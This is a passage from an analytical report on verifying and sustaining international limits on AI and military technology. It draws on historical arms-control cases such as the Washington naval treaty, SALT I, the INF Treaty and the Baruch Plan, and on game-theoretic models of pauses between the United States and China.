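Between the world wars, governments could follow each other's battleship building through spies and the press, so the Washington naval treaty needed no inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder to watch because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to military ones. Inspections could have solved this problem. Britain and France thought Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked.

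Britain refused to accept inspections itself because its stocks of war material had run so low, a shortage the head of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard." The government worried most that France would see the shortage, because France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and would have had reason to doubt it. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

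Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference records for another explanation, that governments tried to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. At the conferences, each state argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

The talks that led to the INF Treaty come closest to a controlled comparison, since the same two states negotiated twice over the same missiles. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which critics said would have opened even Kellogg's cereal factory. The Soviet Union refused. American officials later realized they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth technology and radar.

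In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked to monitor the gate of a single missile plant permanently. The plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. An X-ray device at the gate could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. The Soviets remained sensitive about secrets, and later complained that the device's images were several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed.

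Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to lose from inspections. In August 1986 the head of the General Staff warned the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame," meaning the weakness and disorganization of Soviet divisions there. The political leaders decided that inspections would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power, and outvoted him.

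The comparison is imperfect because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and changed much else in Soviet policy. But the gate device made inspection less revealing regardless of who led the Soviet Union.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The theory therefore applies to some of the largest arms races in history. But the 40% is not an estimate of how much arming the trade-off caused, because it covers everything spent in those races, including what states would still have spent under any agreement they could have reached. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off could be responsible for a substantial portion of the failures to control arms.

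### Telling military technology from civilian

Almost any military technology has civilian uses, but some are much harder to limit than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains this with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

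Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 kinds of weapons technology. Some of these changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to a deal | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. Deals rely on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Deals need a narrow scope or close inspection, which states can often tolerate | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. Almost no deals |

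Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table the "dead zone." The one agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's army, so governments have let inspectors in.

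Anti-satellite weapons fall in the dead zone, and three rounds of talks about them failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as a weapon, and the United States could find no way to prove that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk."

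Limits on recent drones would also be hard to verify. A deal that traded limits on American computing power for limits on Chinese drones would need a way to count the drones, and many military drones look just like civilian ones. Inspectors could visit civilian factories to check that they weren't making armed drones, but they would also learn how many drones China could produce in a war and which factories to bomb. Limits on early military drones would be easier to verify, so a limit on large types with no civilian equivalent might still be possible.

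Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, and think attempts to limit it "will face insurmountable challenges." They suggest that governments regulate behavior instead of capability, because others can observe the effects of behavior. But under such rules, nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done.

This forecast is convincing for software but less so for computing power. Coe and Vaynman's data cover complete weapons and the platforms that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors. A limit on computing power can also apply to both military and civilian chips, so no one has to tell them apart. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman imagine a similar solution for the interwar period, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been easy to check but ruinous for their economies. A cap on all AI chips would likewise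 be easier to verify than a cap on military ones, but it would have an economic cost.

### How small a data center can hide

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international limits on AI and ask where enforcement would fail first. They expect finding undeclared chips to be the hardest job.

A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which are unusual on such a small building. A center with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and hotels. One with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive features visible from outside. A computer program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single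 study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

They also caution that these figures are for data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. They can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes China's Horinger data center, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

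Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals would cap the number of operations used to train a model, at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the lowest cap in about a month. A cluster of 10,000 would take about eight years to reach the highest cap, and one of 100,000 about ten months. A leader could therefore check a high cap fairly well with satellites and spies, in something close to a closed deal, but could not check a low cap that way. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that caps will have to fall as better methods let developers do more with less computing power.

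Finding a data center doesn't reveal what it is doing. Verifying a rule that limits training but not everyday use, like the cap on research that Parrack considers, requires some view of the inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines methods including network taps, sensors that measure power use, and partial reruns of the work an owner has declared. A rerun checks whether the declared program and data produce the declared result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that neither state has to trust the chips inside.

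A chip shutdown is the simplest limit to verify, because an inspector can confirm that a building has no power without learning anything about the models inside. But an idle data center earns nothing, so a shutdown is one of the most expensive limits to accept.

Limits on research into better methods would be harder to check than limits on computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible techniques, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready for use.

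### Software in a weapon

An inspector can measure a missile's length, weight and radioactive warhead. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no comparable features to measure. Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, but their methods don't yet give results that experts on both sides would accept as conclusive. An inspector with a weapon's complete software might still be unable to predict how it would behave in battle.

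An army could also install different software soon after inspectors confirmed that a drone needs a person's approval before it fires. Even if the software stayed the same, the person might approve every target without looking. A rule that a human must decide is partly about how carefully that person thinks, and inspectors can't check that by examining the software.

| Limit | What a state can check from outside | What cooperation could add | Secrets most at risk |
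|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in large data centers | Most of it | Declarations and visits | Total capacity and weak points in the power supply |
| Size of training runs | An upper bound, from the number of chips | Records, reruns and network taps | Training methods and customers' data |
| Number of small drones | Little | Factory visits | Wartime production capacity |
| Software in a fielded weapon | Almost nothing | Code reviews and supervised tests | How the weapon finds targets and how to fool it |
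| A person decides on each attack | Little, and only after an attack | Tamper-resistant records | Command procedures and reaction times |

False alarms are another difficulty. Coe and Vaynman's model has none, but they note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished. Inspectors could easily confuse civilian and military uses of software that has both.

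Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting only the computing power used for military systems, which would spare the civilian economy. Their idea depends on a close link between computing power and military risk, which they present as a hypothesis for others to test. Such a limit would also require telling military chips from civilian ones, a problem that a general cap avoids.

### Guarantees built into chips

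Aarne and Petrie studied AI chips that might let a state prove it has followed a rule without revealing anything else. Each chip would come with a second, "guarantee" processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could report, for example, that the chip had taken no part in a training run above a certain size, while keeping the data and the program secret. It could also block forbidden work, which would stop the state from breaking the rule even with smuggled chips.

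If these devices worked, they would do for computing what the X-ray machine did at the Soviet missile plant. But both states would have to trust them. American companies design most advanced chips, and China would suspect hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One solution would be to put a guarantee processor from each side on every chip and have the chip lock if the two disagreed. The states would still need a case around the processors that both trusted, perhaps one side's case inside the other's.

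Someone could also tamper with the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would catch at least one of them 63% of the time, but with 100 compromised devices the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defense against an illegal training run, which would take a great many compromised chips, but it is almost useless against the theft of a model, which may take only one compromised device.

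Millions of existing chips lack these guarantees, so a state would have to register or retire its old chips before its rival could rely on the guarantees in the new ones.

For weapons, Aarne and Petrie regard the idea as speculative. Such a device might prove that a drone needed a person's approval to attack. But someone would first have to turn "a person's approval" into a rule that a processor could check, and the army might swap the chip for an unrestricted one as soon as a war began. A civilian chip that locked itself when put to military use would be harder still to make, because a chip can't easily detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

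Devices that can switch off a rival's chips would also affect the bargaining. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could hold a veto over much of the other's computing power. They don't expect states to use the veto often, but it would give a state that was behind leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The follower therefore has good reason to want these devices, and the leader has good reason to accept only devices that report and can't switch chips off.

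### What each side would give away

The two sides would have different secrets to protect. In 1951 the CIA studied what the United States and the Soviet Union would each learn from mutual inspections. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" in atomic research, where Soviet spies knew little, and the United States to gain more from seeing general conditions in a closed society.

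Something similar is likely in AI, where the leader's most valuable secrets are its methods. If Chinese inspectors reviewed the code for an American training run, they might learn how to train a similar model with fewer chips. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this kind of loss because it assumes that inspections help the inspecting state in a conflict but don't help it arm. In the example with a surplus of 3, a leak that raised an inspecting state's chance of arming from 0.1 to 0.2 per period would raise the detection rate needed to restrain that state from 0.17 to 0.39, so inspections could make the deal harder to enforce.

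The follower's secrets are more likely to be weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would already have revealed anything that improved its position, so what inspectors find will tend to weaken that position. A survey of Chinese data centers might show that the army had fewer working chips than Washington believed. The United States would have less reason to make concessions, just as France would have had less reason to trust a Britain with empty stores. Chinese officials might also have personal reasons to resist inspections, as the Soviet generals did, if the results would show their superiors how little some programs had achieved.

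Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could reduce these risks by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that the other side's spies hadn't infiltrated it. Spies did infiltrate the inspection teams in Iraq. A narrow measurement, like the one at the missile plant's gate, requires less trust because it gives spies less information to steal.

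Export controls make the follower's problem worse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check where exported chips are and who is using them, such as video inspections of data centers and audits of cloud companies. It presents export enforcement as a chance to test tools that a later international agreement could use. To China, this overlap looks like a threat, because a complete register of its chips would show which ones it had smuggled and which suppliers it depended on, and the United States could use the register to cut them off. Iraq faced the same problem when the United States wanted inspections while also trying to bring down its government. China would have little reason to open its data centers unless the United States credibly promised not to use what it learned to tighten export controls.

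## Commitment: whether a deal survives while the gap closes

Inspections can show that a state is keeping an agreement now, but not what it will do in two years, when it may be stronger and able to demand better terms. A leader therefore has to ask how long a deal with a rising follower would last, and the follower has to ask what the leader would do with any advantage the deal left in place.

### Why a rising state can't promise enough

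Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains how these worries can start a war even between states that understand each other perfectly. A state that is about to become stronger would like to promise its rival that it will keep accepting its present share. But no court can enforce that promise, and once the state is stronger it will do better by asking for more. The declining state can foresee this, so it may fight while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's account, it does so because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

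In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two states save by not fighting.

With a discount factor of 0.9, as in Spaniel's example, a prize worth 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. War would destroy a fifth of that and leave the winner with 8. The leader would have an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 40% chance from the next period on.

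- Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to the leader and 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to the follower. Peace saves the 2 that war would destroy.
- From the next period, the follower could get 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. That is worth 0.9 × 4.8 = 4.32 today.
- The follower's position therefore improves by 4.32 − 1.6 = 2.72, which is more than the 2 that peace saves.

The follower can offer at most the whole prize for this period. That would leave the leader with 1 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 5.68, so the leader fights. If the same shift took three periods instead of one, the follower could give up the whole prize for all three. Waiting would then be worth about 6.5 to the leader, so the leader would keep the peace.

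For states that care nearly as much about the future as about the present, Powell's condition becomes simpler. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the declining state fights when

(rise in the rival's chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rise has to be more than 25 percentage points to justify war. If war destroys half or more, no rise is large enough. A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than half, so the model gives little reason to expect one over AI. Sabotage and sanctions do less damage, so a smaller rise could justify them, even though they would only delay a rival.

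In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell doubts that shifts this large are common, because a country that sees its rival growing can spend more on its own forces. The strongest statistical evidence for the theory comes from politics in U.S. states, where parties that expect to lose power try to lock in their policies.

Before the First World War, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

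With AI, either state could be the declining power. The leader loses ground if the follower catches up, but if the leader is about to build something decisive, the follower has more reason to act first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if a state can't credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

### What each side has to promise

| Promise | Made by | Reason to break it | What could make it believable |
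|---|---|---|---|
| Not to advance in secret | The follower, and in a freeze the leader too | A head start | Detection while the rival can still respond |
| Not to exploit what inspectors learn | Mainly the leader | Targets, weak points and smuggled chips | Narrow inspections |
| Not to use its lead for coercion | The leader | Better terms in other disputes | A high cost for breaking its word |
| To keep paying | The leader | The follower can no longer catch up | The follower keeps the ability to resume |

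Some of these promises are hard to combine. In Spaniel's model, the leader makes concessions only while the follower could still catch up. This gives the follower a reason to keep its laboratories and chip factories, which it can also use to break the deal in secret.

### How a leader could show restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest see two main difficulties with an American promise not to threaten other countries' survival. Costs that look large today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. New leaders might also take over, or the current ones might change their minds once they had that much power.

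A public promise works only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. Suppose that lost trust and public anger would amount to a loss of 3. The government would then keep the promise if breaking it brought a gain of 2, but not if it brought a gain of 50. The loss may also be small, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and other countries could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

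Spending money to look peaceful doesn't help the catching-up power, because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack. It would spend the same amount and wait until it had caught up.

A deposit that the United States would lose by attacking is more promising. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them after an attack. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so the arrangement wouldn't have an end date after which the United States could attack without losing them. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than what it would gain by attacking, and a very powerful United States might take the chips back by force.

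Congress could also require presidents to consult it before a first strike, but the wording would need to cover attacks by automated systems, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

The United States could also build limits into its weapons, for example by making missiles disable themselves in a rival's airspace. A computer can determine a missile's location more easily than it can judge who attacked first. The rival would still need to know that the United States had no unrestricted missiles elsewhere.

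Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be too weak alone, but several together might be enough. They also point out that a rival might expect the American advantage to be temporary. The promise would then only have to last until the rival caught up, so a follower closing the gap quickly needs less reassurance than one that expects to stay behind.

Even a believable promise to respect China's survival would leave out much of what Fearon's declining state fears. The United States could keep that promise and still use a lead in AI to get its way over trade or Taiwan. With ordinary military AI, however, the United States would also gain less by breaking a promise. Losing a trade deal might outweigh whatever it could get from a six-month lead in targeting software.

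### How long there is to respond

The follower's promise not to advance in secret is believable only if the leader could catch a breach in time to respond. The response window is the time a state has to act after its rival starts to break an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models how this window changes while the United States and China both pause frontier AI development.

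In the model, diffusion of the leader's knowledge closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. The follower then has to rely on its own research, which is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped.

The 12 months is an assumption. It and the six-month lag both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the rate of diffusion to fit them. That rate implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If it supplied only 41%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months. Nobody has measured this share for China.

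The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks even while both sides comply. In the model, each country's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not it is developing new AI models. A follower that starts to cheat after a year of the pause is no closer to the leader than before, but it has four times as much computing power, so it needs 8.6 months to catch up instead of 12. After two years, it needs 5.7 months.

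### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other country catches the breach in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1.0.

A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival catches it in time. Cheating therefore has no expected gain if the chance of being caught is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. A 32% chance is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds, but one that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

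As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance, so the cost of monitoring rises in inverse proportion to the window. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from a joint pause and won't pay more than that for monitoring. In general, a deal can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of monitoring to each country | Can the deal hold? |
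|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the deal can hold until month 31.8 of a planned 36. By then, a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, so this limit no longer matters. If monitoring costs twice as much, the deal can't start.

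A follower with more computing power catches up sooner. If it had as much as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The deal couldn't start at the original cost, but it could at half that cost.

These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control. Four other assumptions matter:

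- **Being overtaken is decisive.** In the model's own scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first if it restarts after 36 months. The deal therefore needs protecting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.
- **The leader's own cheating takes 12 months to become decisive throughout the pause.** If that window shrinks as its computing power grows, the deal may hold only until month 12.4.
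- **Monitoring never gives a false alarm.**
- **Inspectors learn nothing else of value.** The model counts the money spent on monitoring but leaves out the transparency-security trade-off.

That last omission could matter a lot. If inspections also exposed secrets worth 0.3 to each country, only 1.2 of the gain would be left to offset the burden of monitoring, and the deal would last until about month 12 instead of month 18.9.

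A shared danger helps bring states to an agreement, but a very large one can make the agreement harder to enforce. A joint race has a 40% chance of catastrophe in the payoffs above, but an 80% chance in the scenario on which Gan bases the follower's progress. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would be empty. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the deal can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the leader would restart at once if it caught the follower cheating, but each side gains so little from cooperating that the deal fails almost immediately.

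Most drones and targeting software pose no risk of catastrophe, so cooperation on them saves only the cost of development. If the chance of catastrophe is zero and the other figures stay the same, each country gains 0.6 from the deal, and the response window would have to be about 54 months, which is very long for software. The result also depends on the value of control, which Gan sets at 4. If it were only 1, a country would lose more than it gained by cheating, and the deal would need no monitoring. A limit on expensive weapons that give a modest advantage could therefore last, while a limit on cheap software that could decide a war probably wouldn't.

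### Keeping a freeze alive

Suppose the two countries agree to stop where they are, which leaves the follower six months behind. They could try to make this freeze last in several ways.

The simplest way to help a deal survive is to keep it short. In the main case, a follower that cheated undetected from the first day of an 11-month freeze would still be behind when the leader restarted. But the leader could safely pause for that long without an agreement. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the leader pauses alone and to 27% if both pause, assuming that the danger ends once one country reaches the most advanced level. The leader's main gain from a short agreement is keeping its whole lead.

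The two sides could renew a short freeze after a review, but then Fearon's problem returns. The follower would have more chips at each renewal and could catch up faster, so it could demand better terms. A leader that expected this might prefer not to agree to the first freeze.

The agreement also has to say how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found no conditions for ending the whole treaty in any of the treaties it reviewed on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. They mostly say what happens if one member wants to leave. Finke recommends a fixed term for an AI agreement, during which a new organization works out the conditions for safely resuming development. A date is easy to check but doesn't show whether the danger has passed. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict.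 Developers could also spend the last months of a fixed term preparing to race.

Under Finke's proposal, a state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Without a legal way out, a government that changed its mind would be more likely to cheat. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a leading data center so far, and has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly gets enough chips to compete. Between the two main parties, notice helps only if inspections continue until the last day. After a two-year freeze, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in about five weeks.

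A limit on new chips addresses the cause of the shrinking window, because the follower's catch-up time would stop falling if neither country could add computing power. In Gan's main case, the deal would last only until month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) finds that shifts in power never lead to war when states know each other's strength and can negotiate over what produces it. Demilitarized zones are one way states limit their own ability to attack. Fearon likewise notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own growth, since this may save it from an attack.

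However, a limit on all new chips would be very expensive for both economies and would lock in the American lead in computing power. China would probably want a higher limit for itself, which would give it more computing power to cheat with.

Faster detection and a faster response are less costly to the economy. The standard has to tighten over time, because inspectors who take ten months to find a breach are in time at the beginning of the freeze but more than a month too late after a year. A delay in restarting also shortens the deal. If the leader needs one month to restart, the deal can last until month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9. The leader could keep staff and data centers ready to restart, but the follower might see this as preparation for cheating.

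The two sides could also agree to do the same amount of safety research during the freeze. Gan estimates that this would make cooperation safer and extend the deal to month 25.5.

### Why a follower would sign

These measures help a freeze last, but they don't give the follower a reason to accept second place. In Gan's main case, the follower has a fairly good reason, because the two sides would share control equally after either a race or a joint pause. The follower loses nothing by pausing and avoids some of the danger and cost of racing.

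That favors the follower, since a leader with a head start would probably do better in a race. If the leader's share is 60%, the follower still gains from the freeze, but less than before, and it gains more by cheating. The deal then lasts only until month 2.9. By the same formulas, the deal couldn't start if the leader's share were above about 62%.

A follower that expects to catch up gives up even more in a freeze, because its future share would be larger than its present one. It might still sign if the leader compensated it enough, or if it expected sabotage or tighter sanctions otherwise, since a freeze removes the shift in power that would give the leader a reason to use them. But a freeze signed under that threat would require the leader to promise to drop it, and China would want to see export controls loosened before it believed that promise.

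The follower would probably prefer a freeze at the leader's present level, so that it could catch up before stopping. But a head start gives the leader time to respond to cheating. In a simplified version of Gan's model with constant research speeds, halving the gap cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, so the two sides would need about 50% more monitoring. At parity, either country would move ahead as soon as it cheated, so a deal could start only if a cheater needed a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. The deal could last until month 12.4 if the cheater needed 12 months of progress, but it couldn't start if six months were enough.

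## What happened when earlier leaders faced a rival catching up

In Gan's model, a pause is hardest to sustain when the two sides are nearly equal. Yet the leading power accepted limits on battleships in 1922 and on long-range missiles in 1972, just as its rival was drawing level. To see whether the rival's progress explains these agreements, we can compare them with three cases that produced no limits. For each case, we ask how large the lead was, what the rival could credibly build, how anyone could check compliance, who proposed limits, and what followed.

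### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international agency to control and inspect atomic work everywhere. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each one only after the matching stage of international control was in place. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

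The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with disarmament before inspections. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported its counterproposal to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Only the United States had any atomic weapons, so it would have disarmed before it knew whether inspections worked.

The order of steps in Baruch's plan would have exposed the follower to a similar risk. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its program and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Moscow would then have had little leverage to make Washington carry out the later stages, which is the commitment problem that Spaniel describes. Giving up the veto would have made Moscow's position worse, since the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN.

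The commission adopted Baruch's terms on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council was enough to stop the plan, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. Both countries kept working on bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

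Better American terms might have helped. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, none of them friendly to Moscow, were unhappy with American inflexibility. Two weeks before the vote, a UN committee had unanimously approved a disarmament resolution that used most of the wording proposed by the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. But that resolution, as Time pointed out, mentioned neither punishments nor vetoes, so Moscow could support it without giving anything up. The Soviet Union was already running a crash program to build a bomb, and it might not have stopped for any offer Washington could have made.

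### The Washington naval treaty, 1922

After the First World War, governments measured naval strength mainly in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain had the most, but the United States was richer, and in 1916 Congress had approved sixteen new ones. If the United States had finished them, its fleet would have rivaled Britain's and been more modern. Britain could have kept its lead only by starting an expensive new shipbuilding program while it was deep in debt, partly to the United States.

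The American threat to build was believable because many of the ships were already under construction. But building them was expensive, and by 1921 Congress was reluctant to keep paying. When a naval conference opened in Washington that November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap fifteen capital ships the United States was building if Britain and Japan gave up ships too. The treaty, signed in February 1922, allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnage in capital ships and Japan about three-fifths as much.

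The treaty is close to the bargain in Spaniel's model. The United States could clearly catch up with Britain but still had to spend a lot to do so, and both sides saved money by stopping. Britain gave up a lead it expected to lose anyway, and the United States got parity without paying for the whole program. But the two countries were on good terms and neither seriously expected to fight the other, so the treaty is a poor guide to how the United States would react if China caught up.

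Compliance was easy to check. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship "from one source or another" before long, and a French delegate thought nobody could lay a keel without the world knowing. Coe and Vaynman explain that the ships also took years to build, so a government that discovered a violation would have had plenty of time to respond. Spies could have missed a ship slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty thought such violations hardly mattered.

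Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers spent less on large warships for more than a decade than they otherwise would have, though they kept building other arms. Some of the naval competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty didn't limit their number. Japan accepted a lower ceiling than its rivals for twelve years, but after its politics changed, it gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Nothing in the treaty could keep Japan in once its leaders wanted a larger fleet.

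### SALT I and the freeze that failed

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The United States was far ahead, so a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind, and the talks failed. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the SALT I agreements, which were the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement that capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

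Coe and Vaynman attribute the different results to satellites. Land-based missiles sat in fixed silos, and by the time of SALT I, each side could count the other's silos by satellite well enough that neither needed inspectors. Satellite images could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside a silo, which helps explain why the Interim Agreement limited silos but not warheads.

The balance had also changed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, says the Nixon administration joined the talks because the two arsenals had reached parity. After the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the Soviet Union had expanded its missile force quickly, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based missiles. During the negotiations the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year on land and at sea. A freeze in 1964 would mainly have stopped the Soviet Union while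 it was behind, but by 1971 it would stop a rival building faster than the United States.

Washington could also offer to limit its missile defense program, Safeguard. Garrity and Mahan trace the bargaining in *Nixon and Arms Control*, using President Richard Nixon's secret White House recordings. Safeguard was much more ambitious than the Soviet defense program, at least on paper, with up to twelve sites planned. In December 1970, Moscow proposed limiting missile defenses first and leaving offensive missiles for later, which would have let its own buildup continue. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused to limit Safeguard unless Moscow stopped adding offensive missiles. Kissinger made the offer privately to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in January 1971, and the two governments announced a deal along those lines in May.

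Each side therefore gave up growth in an area where it was doing well, much as the United States and China might trade limits on computing power for limits on drones. But Nixon's position was weaker than it looked, because Congress was turning against Safeguard. He met leading senators to ask them not to undermine the program during the talks.

The Soviet missile buildup gave Washington a reason to want a limit, and satellites let both sides verify one. Because both developments took place between 1964 and 1972, we can't tell whether either alone would have led to an agreement. The buildup better explains the terms, which allowed Moscow about 1,600 land-based missiles and Washington 1,054. American officials defended these numbers by pointing to warheads. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), Kissinger's deputy told Ronald Reagan that the missiles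 allowed to the United States would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Critics still accused Nixon of surrendering American superiority.

Besides growth and satellites, domestic politics helped bring about the deal. The Vietnam War had left Americans with little desire for an expensive arms race, and the White House was under pressure to show progress toward peace. Nixon cared much more about the political benefits than the limits themselves, and shortly before he signed, he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT.

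### A lead the United States kept for four years

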